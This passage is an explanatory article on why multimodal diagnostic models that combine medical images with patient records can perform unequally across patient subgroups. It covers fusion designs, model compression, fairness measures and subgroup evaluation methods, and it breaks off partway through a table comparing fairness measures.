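# Subgroup performance gaps in diagnostic AI that combines medical images with patient records

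## How diagnostic models combine images with patient records, and what a subgroup gap is

Multimodal diagnostic models use more than one kind of medical data to estimate whether a patient has a disease. A common type combines one medical image with tabular patient data, such as age, sex, laboratory values and earlier diagnoses, which a hospital stores as columns of a table. Researchers also call these data metadata or the electronic health record (EHR). A model's accuracy can differ between groups of patients, such as the old and the young, and this difference is called a subgroup gap. The gap depends partly on how the builders combine the two inputs and on what they do to reduce the computation needed to run the model.

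A chest radiograph alone is not enough to tell whether a patient has pneumonia, as Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*. Cloudy patches point to pneumonia in someone with a fever and a high white blood cell count, but in someone with neither, similar patches may come from collapsed lung tissue, fluid in the lungs or even cancer. Tariq, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal artificial intelligence models for radiology*, describe a problem caused by missing context at their own institution. Several times a day, an image-only model that looks for bleeding inside the skull alerts radiologists to a patient who has just had surgery, in whom some blood is normal.

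Researchers now routinely combine chest radiographs and patient records, according to *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026), and two linked public databases, MIMIC-CXR for radiographs and MIMIC-IV for records, make this easy to do at scale. The record is often the stronger input. In *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026), a model using only the record reached an AUROC of 0.757 and a model using only the radiograph reached 0.711, while combining the two gave a higher value than either. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

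### What an encoder produces

A radiograph enters the model as a grid of brightness values. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 50,176 numbers, none of which means much alone. An image encoder turns them into a shorter list of numbers called features. Most encoders in this field are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across the image. The first layers respond to edges and the later ones to larger patterns. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of where its pattern occurs and how strongly. Averaging each map gives one number per pattern. ResNet-50, a widely used image encoder, produces 2,048 features, whereas TabNet, an encoder for tables, typically produces 128 (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *AMF-MedIT*).

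The patient record needs less preparation than the image. Age becomes a scaled number, sex a 0 or a 1, and each previous illness a column with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Extra columns can mark missing values. In *Combining 3D Image and Tabular Data*, Pölsterl, Wolf and Wachinger (2021) turned nine variables into fifteen columns by adding a marker for each of the six that might be missing. Some models pass these columns straight to the final step, and others first send them through a small encoder.

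The final step is a classifier. In its simplest form, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. During training, an algorithm compares that probability with the known diagnosis and passes the error backwards through the network to adjust the weights. The main designs differ in where they combine the images with the patient records and in how far back through the network the error is passed.

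### Ways of joining the two inputs

Early fusion combines the image and the patient record before a single model processes them. Because the record is a row of values, builders first reduce the image to measurements, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, and add these to the patient's age, sex and previous illnesses. The model then trains on the combined row. This method is simple and works with traditional statistical models, but it loses any information in the image that the measurements don't capture.

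In joint fusion, the image encoder's features and the patient record enter a shared final network, and the prediction error is used to train the encoder as well as that network. The encoder can therefore adapt to what the record already supplies. Pölsterl and colleagues point out that an encoder trained on images alone may learn features for information already in the record, such as the patient's age. In joint training, learning such features doesn't reduce the error further. However, joint training needs more patients, and one input can dominate so that the encoder for the other learns too little, which is called modality imbalance.

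Late fusion of features keeps the image and record encoders separate until the end, then joins their feature lists and trains a small classifier on the result. Often both encoders are pretrained and frozen, so their weights no longer change. Gu, Saito and Ma, in *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout*, built such a model for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, using 1,837 chest CT scans and eight columns of the patient record. It reached an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.819 for the best version of RadFusion, an earlier late-fusion model. Most of the improvement came from the basic design, since the small network on top of the frozen encoders reached 0.837 with ordinary training, without the techniques named in the paper's title.

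Papers name these designs inconsistently. Huang and colleagues would call a classifier trained on frozen features early fusion, because the training error is not propagated back to the encoders, and they reserve "late fusion" for combining predictions. Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues (2026), in *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, also call concatenated encoder features early fusion. Other researchers use "late fusion" for features combined just before the classifier, even when the encoders are trained along with it. Readers therefore have to check whether a study combined features or predictions, and which parts of the model it trained.

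Placing features side by side also has a mathematical limit. If z stands for the image features and x for the patient's row, a classifier with one layer computes

score = w·z + v·x + b

where w and v are lists of weights and b is a constant. The record's share, v·x, is the same whatever the radiograph shows. An age of 80 adds the same amount to the score of a patient with clear lungs as to that of a patient with cloudy ones. A second layer lifts this restriction, though the record still meets only the summary of the image and cannot change how the encoder processes the picture.

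Late fusion of predictions joins even less. Two complete models each produce a probability, and a rule combines them:

p = a × p(image) + (1 − a) × p(record)

If the two models are given equal weight, a probability of 0.70 from the image model and 0.30 from the record model average to 0.50. *Multimodal fusion with deep neural networks for leveraging CT imaging*, which compares seven designs for pulmonary embolism, includes this kind of average. A small neural network can replace the average. *Fusion of X-Ray Images and Clinical Data*, a paper on osteoporosis, uses a layer of 32 artificial neurons to combine the probabilities from an X-ray model and from a model of age, sex, body mass index and blood tests.

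Sources disagree on whether late fusion can handle a missing input. Huang and colleagues list this as an advantage, while Tariq and colleagues say that no traditional design, including late fusion, can handle missing data. Both can be right, because a model that averages its predictions can leave out a missing one, but a network trained to combine two probabilities needs both. This matters because complete pairs of images and records are scarce. In *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 26,947 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and found a chest radiograph from around the time of admission for only 7,149.

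Feature modulation works inside the image encoder. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, devised the best-known version to answer questions about pictures of simple solid shapes. FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation. A small side network processes the question and outputs two numbers for each feature map, a scale γ and a shift β. In a diagnostic model the patient's row x replaces the question, and each feature map F becomes

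F′ = γ(x) × F + β(x)

Suppose one map responds to hazy patches, and its response is 0.8 in two patients. The first patient is 80 and has heart failure, which often causes haze through fluid. The side network might output a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0, which lowers the response to 0.4. The second patient is 30 with no previous illness, and the network might output a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −0.2, which raises the response to 1.0. A scale of zero switches a map off, and a negative scale reverses it. The method needs only two numbers per map, and the computation it needs does not grow with the resolution of the image.

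DAFT, the Dynamic Affine Feature Map Transform of Pölsterl and colleagues, keeps the formula but computes the scale and the shift from the image and the record together:

F′ = α(F, x) × F + β(F, x)

DAFT averages each feature map to one number, appends the values from the patient's record, passes the combined list through a narrow layer and outputs a scale α and a shift β for every map. Pölsterl and colleagues placed it in the last block of the encoder, where the maps represent large patterns. They tested it on brain MRI scans, sorting people into healthy, mildly impaired and demented. DAFT reached a balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the three classes) of 0.622, compared with 0.601 for FiLM and about 0.59 for the best concatenation network. When they fixed the scale at 1, leaving only the shift, DAFT's balanced accuracy fell to 0.581. This fits Perez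 and colleagues' observation that concatenation amounts to a shift without a scale.

DAFT's lead of 0.021 is smaller than the standard deviation of its own results over the five test rounds, 0.044, and it has not led on every task. In the pulmonary embolism comparison by Gu and colleagues, DAFT reached an AUROC of 0.739, while an image-only model and a record-only model each reached 0.758. In a review of fusion in general, Huang and colleagues screened 985 studies and kept 17. They found that fusion mostly improved on a single input, but that no one strategy was best across medical fields. They also warn that positive results may be more likely to be published.

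### Why builders economise

Tariq and colleagues write that, in practice, the choice of fusion method depends on the data, the computing resources and the clinical use. A clinic may have to run a model on an ordinary office computer or a portable X-ray machine's processor. The image model ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million weights, which take up about 100 megabytes at 32 bits each, and processing each radiograph requires billions of multiplications. These take time and energy, so a battery-powered device runs for less time between charges.

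The other reason is that datasets are small. A network with millions of weights and a few thousand patients can memorise its training cases and then fail on new ones. Cross-attention is a more elaborate kind of fusion that compares features of one input with those of the other in pairs. Yu and colleagues say it needs a lot of data and is computationally inefficient.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use a lightweight encoder, one with few parameters, and this does not always reduce accuracy. MobileNet, designed for phones, has a few million parameters. Hsieh, Nobre and colleagues (2023), in *MDF-Net for abnormality detection by fusing X-rays with clinical data*, compared it with four other encoder families in a model that marks abnormal regions on chest radiographs using the patient's clinical data. MobileNet did best, which they attribute to its low complexity and its ability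 to learn from a small dataset.

Freezing an encoder reduces the computation needed to train the model, but not to run it. Gu and colleagues trained only 2.52 million parameters, which took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

Compression produces a smaller model from a trained one. Pruning removes weights, usually those closest to zero. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits; going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory to a quarter and leaves 256 possible values per weight. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, so it learns from graded scores such as 0.7 instead of just yes-or-no diagnoses. Most experiments on how compression affects subgroups use image-only models, and their results may not hold for models that also use patient records.

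Builders can also average the scores of two separate models, one for images and one for records, instead of training them jointly. Two hospital teams could then train their models independently. But a given change in the image score moves the result by the same amount for every patient, whatever the record contains.

### Measuring a gap

A model outputs a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. With a shared threshold of 0.5, the model flags every patient who scores above 0.5 for pneumonia, regardless of group. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the disease that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease that it flags. The table gives invented results for 200 patients, including 20 with pneumonia in each age group.

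| | Aged 75 and over | Aged 18 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 18 | 10 |
| Pneumonia, missed | 2 | 10 |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 12 | 4 |
| No pneumonia, not flagged | 68 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 5% |

The model is right about 86 patients in each group, so comparing accuracy alone would show no gap, but sensitivity differs by 40 percentage points. Worst-group performance is the value of a measure in the group where it is lowest. Here, worst-group sensitivity is 50%, compared with 70% for all patients together. With only 20 sick patients per group, one patient more or less changes a group's sensitivity by five points, so a real evaluation has to state its statistical error. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* reports large gaps in practice. Three frozen encoders missed 63% to 80% of pulmonary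 embolisms in patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% in those aged 75 to 90.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold. In either column of the table, 20 sick and 80 healthy patients form 1,600 sick-healthy pairs. If the sick patient has the higher score in 1,280 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Subtracting 0.1 from every young patient's score would not change the AUROC among the young, but it would push some sick young patients below the shared threshold and lower the group's sensitivity. Two groups with equal AUROC can therefore receive very unequal care, because the model can miss more of the sick patients in one group than in the other.

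Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted probability of 0.20 for pneumonia, about 20 in 100 should have it. A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in every group. If 100 older and 100 younger patients all receive a prediction of 0.20, and 30 of the older patients and 10 of the younger ones have pneumonia, the overall rate of 40 in 200 matches the prediction. But a doctor who relies on that prediction will underestimate the risk for older patients and overestimate it for younger ones.

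### Which groups, and what the errors cost

Demographic subgroups divide patients by age, sex, race or skin type, and several of these attributes carry diagnostic information. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, give the example of skin type, which changes how a lesion looks and which visual signs matter. They argue that suppressing such attributes to make a model fairer can make its diagnoses worse. Race is harder to handle. Tariq and colleagues call it a social and legal construct that care settings record in different ways. They also note that deep learning models can pick up self-reported race from images, so deleting race from the patient records does not remove the information.

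Clinical subgroups divide patients by hospital, scanner, disease stage or care setting. Tariq and colleagues found that a model for sorting suspected pulmonary embolisms by urgency performed 10% below the validation figures reported to the US Food and Drug Administration when it was used on outpatients. Clinical and demographic subgroups overlap. For example, bedside radiographs in intensive care are normally taken from front to back, so comparing projections partly means comparing very ill patients with less ill ones, who may also differ in age.

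A patient whose pneumonia is missed may go home without antibiotics and return sicker, or too late. Tariq and colleagues consider outpatients the most vulnerable to a missed critical finding, because nobody is nearby to treat them quickly. A false alarm may expose a patient to radiation from another scan, unnecessary antibiotics and days of worry, and frequent false alarms take up radiologists' time. In the table, young patients have most of the missed diagnoses (ten, compared with two for old patients), while old patients have most of the false alarms (twelve, compared with four for young patients).

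Closing a gap does not by itself help anyone. If the clinic raised the threshold for older patients until the model caught only 10 of their 20 pneumonias, sensitivity would be 50% in both groups and the gap would be zero. Eight more older patients would go undiagnosed and no young patient would be better off, though fewer healthy older patients would receive a false alarm. Researchers call this levelling down.

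## Why, in theory, adding patient data or shrinking a model can affect groups unequally

A model that works equally well for two groups may stop doing so when its builders add the patient record or shrink the model. There are four theoretical explanations. The record can raise or lower the scores of a whole group, reveal which group a patient belongs to, or hinder the training of the image encoder. A smaller model may lack the capacity to fit every group. More than one explanation can apply to the same model, but they predict different patterns in the results.

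### Patient data shift a whole group's scores

Suppose that in both group A and group B, an image model's scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0 among patients with a disease and from 0 to 0.8 among patients without it. With a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, the model flags 62.5% of patients with the disease (0.5/0.8) and 37.5% of those without it (0.3/0.8). The builders then average this score with one from a record model, which gives everyone in group A 0.6 and everyone in group B 0.3. A patient in group A now needs an image score above 0.4 to be flagged, because (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5, while a patient in group B needs one above 0.7.

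| | Image only, either group | With the record, group A | With the record, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image score needed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Sensitivity | 62.5% | 75% | 37.5% |
| False positive rate | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

AUROC stays the same because the order of patients within each group does not change.

If the disease really is twice as common in group A, the shift reduces errors. Suppose each group has 800 patients, with 480 sick in A and 240 in B, so the record model's 0.6 and 0.3 match the true rates. The image model alone is wrong about 600 of the 1,600 patients, and the averaged model about 500. Because image scores between 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely in the sick and the healthy, a more accurate rule is to flag everyone in that range in A and nobody in that range in B. This rule makes only 420 errors, but it widens the gap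 in sensitivity, which becomes 100% in A and 25% in B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend applying a single threshold to the most accurate risk estimate available. In a simple version of their argument, the best threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. The threshold is the same for everyone if these harms are the same for everyone. Error rates will then generally differ between groups because the groups' risks differ. Leaving out an informative attribute can also cause harm. In their example, a court risk score ignored sex, and women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five, so the score overstated the women's risk.

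When disease prevalence differs between two groups and a model cannot perfectly separate the sick from the healthy, its predictions cannot be equally reliable in both groups and also have equal error rates (*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, 2017). *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates that result from different prevalence are not in themselves unfair, although miscalibrated scores can be.

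Sick members of group B could object that the averaged model misses 150 of them, compared with 90 for the image model, because other people in their group are healthy. The fall in group B's false alarms, from 210 to 70, benefits only the healthy members. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves say that the case for one threshold weakens if errors harm some people more than others, and that biased labels distort the risk estimates. If doctors have overlooked the disease in group B for years, the recorded prevalence of 0.3 is too low, and the model will overlook it too.

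Adding an attribute can make predictions less accurate for a group. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, with and without columns for sex and age band. Adding the columns lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. There were only 49 men under 30, so their increase amounts to one or two people. The same paper isolates the cause with an invented example, in which the model adjusts its predictions separately for sex and for age band but cannot represent an interaction between the two. Adding the columns cuts the total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 are for young women, for whom the model made no errors without the columns.

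Averaging an image score with a record score has a similar limitation, because the image gets the same weight for every patient. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose training a second model without the group attributes and comparing the two models' errors in each group. This comparison needs enough patients, and *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) derives limits on how many attributes can be tested reliably with a finite dataset.

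The size of the effect depends on how many patients lie near the threshold. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found that race and ethnicity made risk estimates substantially more accurate but brought only modest clinical gains. Most people received the same recommendation either way, and for the others, being screened or not made little difference. The same team reported in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025) that race-aware models may bring a larger benefit when hospitals ration care.

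This explanation assumes that all groups share a threshold, that record scores differ between groups, and that the record's contribution does not depend on the image. Under these assumptions, a group's sensitivity and false positive rate should move in the same direction, and setting a separate threshold for each group can undo the change. Real records also vary within a group, so AUROC may rise somewhat. If adding the record lowered a group's sensitivity and raised its false positive rate, a shift in scores could not be the only cause.

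### Attributes can act as shortcuts

A model that can tell which group a patient belongs to can also learn the errors that doctors made about that group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, studied how this depends on subgroup separability, the ease with which a classifier can identify a patient's group from an image. Their argument starts from a rule of probability:

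P(label | image) = sum over groups of P(label | image, group) × P(group | image)

Suppose doctors missed a quarter of the cases in group B, so the training data label those patients healthy. Suppose also that 60% of patients with a certain kind of image truly have the disease, in either group. The labels will show 60% sick in group A but only 45% in group B. A model that can identify the group will predict 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B, so with a threshold of 0.5 it will miss the sick patients in B. If the model cannot identify the group, and the groups are equally large, it will predict 0.525 for both and flag everyone, because the correct labels in A offset some of the error from the wrong ones in B.

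Low separability does not always protect patients. If doctors had missed half the cases in group B, the blended prediction would be 0.45 and the model would miss the sick patients in both groups. Comparing the groups would show no gap, which is why Jones and colleagues warn that such comparisons can fail to detect biased labels.

Jones and colleagues tested the argument on image-only models, using five datasets of skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest radiographs. Separability varied widely, with a classifier trained to recognise sex reaching an AUROC of 0.642 on retinal photographs and 0.986 on one set of chest radiographs. They then relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained disease models on these labels and tested the models against the original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Where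 separability was higher, accuracy fell more in the mislabelled group, and the other group was mostly unharmed.

Adding a column for sex to the input makes the two groups completely separable. P(group | image) becomes P(group | image, record), which is 1 for the patient's own group and 0 for the other. Jones and colleagues did not test tabular data, so this is a deduction from their equation. It implies that a record matters most when the image reveals little about the patient's group. On chest radiographs, a column for sex adds almost nothing because the model can already recognise sex from the image. On retinal photographs, it removes most of the blending that protected the mislabelled group. Other entries in the record, such as a prostate test or a pregnancy, also reveal a patient's sex.

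A model can also learn a shortcut from correct labels if an attribute is more closely linked to the disease in the training set than in real life. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) built training sets of brain MRI scans in which one sex supplied most of the Alzheimer's cases and the other most of the healthy scans. When they reversed this pattern in the test set, the models performed markedly worse than models trained on data without the skew. A similar test for race produced a smaller drop, probably because there were too few scans from Black participants to create as strong a skew. These models also used images alone, and the skew was deliberate, so the experiment shows that the shortcut is possible but not how common it is.

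Information about a patient's group does no harm by itself. If the labels are correct and the training data resemble the patients the model will be used on, a separate prediction for each group is more accurate. In models trained on the original labels, Jones and colleagues found no significant association between how separable the groups were and how much group information the models encoded. They caution that these labels may already contain some underdiagnosis.

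Evaluators can test whether a model uses the sex column by changing it while keeping the image and the rest of the record the same. If no prediction changes, the model is not using that column. A change does not prove harm, because a correct model may also need the patient's sex. Evaluators therefore need to compare the predictions with diagnoses more reliable than the training labels. If the gap stayed the same after they corrected the labels and removed the skew, that would be evidence against this explanation.

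### One input can hold back the encoder for the other

Modality imbalance can arise in joint training because both encoders learn from the same prediction error. If the record soon predicts most diagnoses, little error remains from which the image encoder can learn. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, derive this for a model that places the features side by side. With two possible diagnoses, where y is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy, their equations reduce to

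score = w·z + v·r + b

correction to the image encoder ∝ (p − y) × (effect of its weights on w·z)

where z stands for the image features, r for the record features and p for the probability that corresponds to the score. The effect of the weights on w·z depends on the image alone, but the error p − y depends on the sum of both contributions.

Early in training, the image encoder has learned nothing, so for a sick patient w·z is 0, while the record already contributes 3. A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and an error of 0.05. In an image-only model, the score would be 0, the probability 0.5 and the error 0.5. The image encoder in the joint model therefore receives about a tenth of the correction. As training continues, the error shrinks further, and the image encoder almost stops changing while its features are still poor.

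Patients with misleading records have the opposite effect. If the record contributes −3 for a sick patient, the error is 0.95 and the correction is nearly twice as large as in an image-only model. But if only one sick patient in 20 has such a record, the average correction is still less than a fifth of the image-only value. The network can also memorise these few patients without learning what their disease looks like. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) describes an extreme case of learning too little. In a late-fusion network with three inputs, one input had almost all the data, yet its encoder reached only 2.6% accuracy inside the network, compared with 74.4% when trained alone. The network had apparently fitted its training cases before any encoder learned useful features.

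Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, prove a related result for a simplified network that adds the features of two inputs. For each class, random starting weights give one input a slight lead. The lead grows, and the encoder for the other input stays close to where it started. The final error rate is approximately

p₁ × μ₁ + p₂ × μ₂

where p is the probability that an input wins and μ is the share of cases in which that input carries too little information. If the record nearly always wins and 10% of patients have a record that does not reveal their disease, the model will be wrong about roughly those 10%, however clear their images are. The proof assumes encoders with a single layer, so it offers a reason to expect the problem in larger networks but no estimate of its size.

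The best evidence for images with tables comes from outside medicine. *Harmonized Tabular-Image Fusion via Gradient-Aligned Alternating Learning* (Huang and Yang, 2026) reports experiments that sorted cars into 286 car models using a photograph and a table describing each car. An image classifier and a table classifier, trained separately, each reached an accuracy of about 0.874. After joint training with simple concatenation, the combined classifier scored 0.8793, but its image branch alone scored 0.0058, close to guessing. Fusion appeared to help slightly, even though the image contributed almost nothing. On photographs of scenes, the image branch's accuracy fell less, from 0.8361 to 0.5544.

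Adding a second input can also raise a model's average score while lowering its score on some cases. *Balanced Audiovisual Dataset for Imbalance Analysis* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared models that classify video clips by sight, by sound or by both. On one dataset, the combined model scored 48.65% overall, compared with 32.44% for the sight-only model. On the clips easiest to recognise by sight, the combined model scored 27.50%, compared with 51.67% for the sight-only model. Weakening the training signal to the dominant input, a method introduced in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022), raised the combined model's score on these clips only to 35.63%. Xia and colleagues chose the clips because a sight-only model had been more confident about them than a sound-only model. This choice favours the sight-only model, so the size of the difference is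 hard to interpret.

In a diagnostic model, the equivalent of such a clip is a patient whose disease shows mainly in the image. A 30-year-old with pneumonia may have no previous illness and unremarkable blood tests, while an 80-year-old's record already suggests a high risk. If such cases are more common among the young, a poorly trained image encoder will miss more young patients. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) motivates its training method by arguing that the two kinds of imbalance reinforce each other in medical models, because different groups may depend on different inputs.

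Researchers disagree about how to describe the problem. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) calls imbalance a structural property of joint training that comes from the shared error. *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* (2025) shows that fusion also weakens the correction that reaches the dominant input's encoder, so both encoders can end up worse than if trained alone. *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) disputes that balance should be the goal and argues that some imbalance gives better results. That seems plausible for a diagnosis that depends mostly on blood tests. For subgroups, it matters most that the image encoder has learned enough for the patients whose diagnosis depends on the image.

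Wei and colleagues' method of measuring this can also refute the explanation. They freeze the image encoder after joint training, train a new classifier on its features and compare the result with an image model trained alone. If the two perform equally well in every group, training with the record has not weakened the image encoder. The comparison needs a strong image-only model, since *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026) warns that weak encoders can exaggerate the benefit of fusion. Models that average two separately trained predictions, or that join features from frozen encoders, cannot have this problem because the record never influences the training of the image encoder. If their gaps are as large as those of jointly trained models, the gaps have another cause.

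### A smaller model may not fit every group

Compression changes a model's weights, and the same change can hurt one group more than another. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived an upper bound on the damage. Let θ be the trained weights and θ′ the weights after pruning, with zeros where the builders removed a weight. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is larger when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. The increase in the average loss of group a is R(a), and

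R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ × d + ½ × λ(H_a) × d² + terms of order d³

where d = ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the distance between the old and the new weights.

The gradient norm ‖g_a‖ is the steepness of the group's loss at the trained weights. If training found the best weights for that group, the norm is zero, and a tiny change to the weights barely raises the loss. The Hessian H_a describes the curvature of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue λ(H_a) is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. A small change to the weights can raise the group's loss much more when this eigenvalue is high than when it is low.

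Suppose pruning moves the weights by a distance of 0.5. For a group with a gradient norm of 0.1 and a largest eigenvalue of 1, the first two terms add up to 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175. For a second group, with values of 0.4 and 4, they add up to 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The second group's bound is four times as high, although both groups use the same pruned model.

Small groups tend to have large gradients because training minimises the average loss over all patients. At the minimum, the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, must cancel. With 900 patients in one group and 100 in the other,

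0.9 × g_large + 0.1 × g_small = 0

so the small group's gradient is nine times as long as the large group's. Tran and colleagues prove this for two groups. The ratio means little if the model fits both groups almost perfectly, because both gradients are then close to zero.

Groups that are hard to diagnose score high for a different reason. Tran and colleagues show that a group's gradient norm is limited by the size of its prediction errors multiplied by how strongly the predictions respond to the weights. The limit on the eigenvalue also depends on the errors, and on p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty that is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99. A group with many uncertain cases therefore has a higher limit, and a small change in the weights can more easily push its patients across the threshold.

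In the main experiment, which used photographs of faces, a group that made up 7% of the data had larger gradients and lost far more accuracy under heavy pruning than a group that made up 42%. The task was to predict ethnicity, so each person's group was also the correct answer. In medicine, a group such as women contains both sick and healthy patients, so the result may not carry over directly. The bound gives only the maximum increase in a group's average loss, so a group with a higher bound is not necessarily harmed more. Average loss can also rise without changing anyone's diagnosis at a given threshold. The bound is most informative for small changes, since the terms it leaves unspecified grow quickly with d.

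The derivation does not depend on how the weights changed, so it also covers quantization, as long as rounding moves them only a short distance. It does not cover distillation, because the small model has its own weights and often a different design. It also does not cover an encoder that was small from the start, because without an earlier, larger version there is no distance d and no extra loss to bound.

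Some of this reasoning also applies to a lightweight encoder. The groups' weighted gradients cancel at the minimum of the training loss for a model of any size. The links between errors, uncertainty and steepness also hold, but they describe how the small model would respond to a further change in its weights, not why it makes errors in the first place. Those errors can arise when two groups require different visual patterns and the encoder has room for only one set, because minimising the average loss then favours the patterns that help the larger group. Suriyakumar and colleagues' model of sex and age failed young women in a similar way, because it had no term for the interaction they needed.

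A lightweight encoder can also help a small group, because a large one may memorise the group's few training cases. Theory alone does not settle whether this benefit outweighs the harm from limited capacity. If larger encoders of the same family, trained on the same patients, show the same gap, limited capacity is not the cause. The explanation for pruning would be wrong if the groups with the largest gradients and eigenvalues before pruning did not tend to lose the most performance afterwards.

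## How a subgroup evaluation is carried out

Evaluators test whether a model works less well for some groups of patients by running the finished model on data from patients who were not in the training set and comparing its errors between groups. They then estimate how much of any difference could come from chance and check whether it appears again at another hospital.

### Decisions made before the test

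Evaluators choose the subgroups before they see any results. Among dozens of possible subgroups, some will differ by chance, and anyone who tests only those after seeing the results will mistake chance differences for real ones. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, call this selective testing a common malpractice.

The performance measure should depend on how doctors will use the prediction. For alarms that detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) recommends comparing the share of missed cases across subgroups at a fixed alarm rate, because survival falls with each hour of delay. For a model that predicts death in hospital, false positives matter too, because they may lead doctors to discuss the goals of treatment with families too early.

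The evaluators then divide the data into training, validation and test sets by patient, so that all of one person's data stays in one set. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026) points out that repeated images of a person share anatomy and scanner settings, so a model can recognise the person instead of the disease. A patient record probably makes this easier, because an exact combination of age, laboratory values and diagnoses is often unique.

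One use of the validation set is to choose among the many versions of a model that training produces. Suppose one version has a sensitivity of 90% in a large group and 78% in a small one, and another has 87% and 82%. If the large group contains 80% of the sick patients, the first version has the higher overall sensitivity (87.6% against 86%), but the second is better for the small group. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) found in *MEDFAIR* that the rule used to choose a version can strongly affect results for the worst-off group, so the same rule should be used for all the models being compared.

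Researchers also use the validation set to choose the threshold. A threshold chosen on the test set would fit those patients and make the model look better than it is. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), a study of 133 image-only models, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues set each threshold so that the model flagged 80% of the validation images showing the disease. They then applied it unchanged to every group and hospital in the test set.

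### Results for each group

For each group, the evaluators compute sensitivity, false positive rate, AUROC and calibration. Accuracy is a poor substitute because it depends on how common the disease is. Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin cancer model and found significant differences between groups in accuracy, but not in AUROC. The accuracy differences apparently arose because the groups had different cancer rates.

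The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort a group's patients into bins by predicted probability and compute

ECE = sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin) × |observed disease rate − mean prediction|

ECE is larger in small groups even when the model is equally well calibrated for everyone. If a model correctly gives every patient a probability of 0.20, the observed rate will miss 0.20 by about 1.4 percentage points on average among 500 patients, and by about 7 points among 20. Sutariya and Petersen therefore consider ECE unsuitable for comparing groups and offer a version that corrects for this bias. Because ECE averages over bins, it can also hide one badly miscalibrated range, so Roy and colleagues also report the largest error in any bin.

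### Composite measures and what they leave out

Papers usually condense the results for all groups into one number. With TPR for sensitivity and FPR for the false positive rate, the common formulas are:

- Largest minus smallest value = max(m) − min(m), for any measure m
- Equal opportunity difference = |TPR of group A − TPR of group B|
- Equalized odds difference = the larger of |TPR of A − TPR of B| and |FPR of A − FPR of B|
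- Worst-group performance = min(m), if higher values are better
- Underdiagnosis rate = sick patients whom the model declares healthy ÷ all sick patients
- ES-AUC = AUROC ÷ (1 + sum over groups of |AUROC − AUROC of the group|)

The next table uses the pneumonia model from the first section. It shows that section's example of levelling down, in which older patients have a higher threshold, alongside two invented alternatives.

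| | Older: TPR / FPR | Younger: TPR / FPR | Equal opportunity difference | Equalized odds difference | Worst-group TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% / 15% | 50% / 5% | 40 points | 40 points | 50% |
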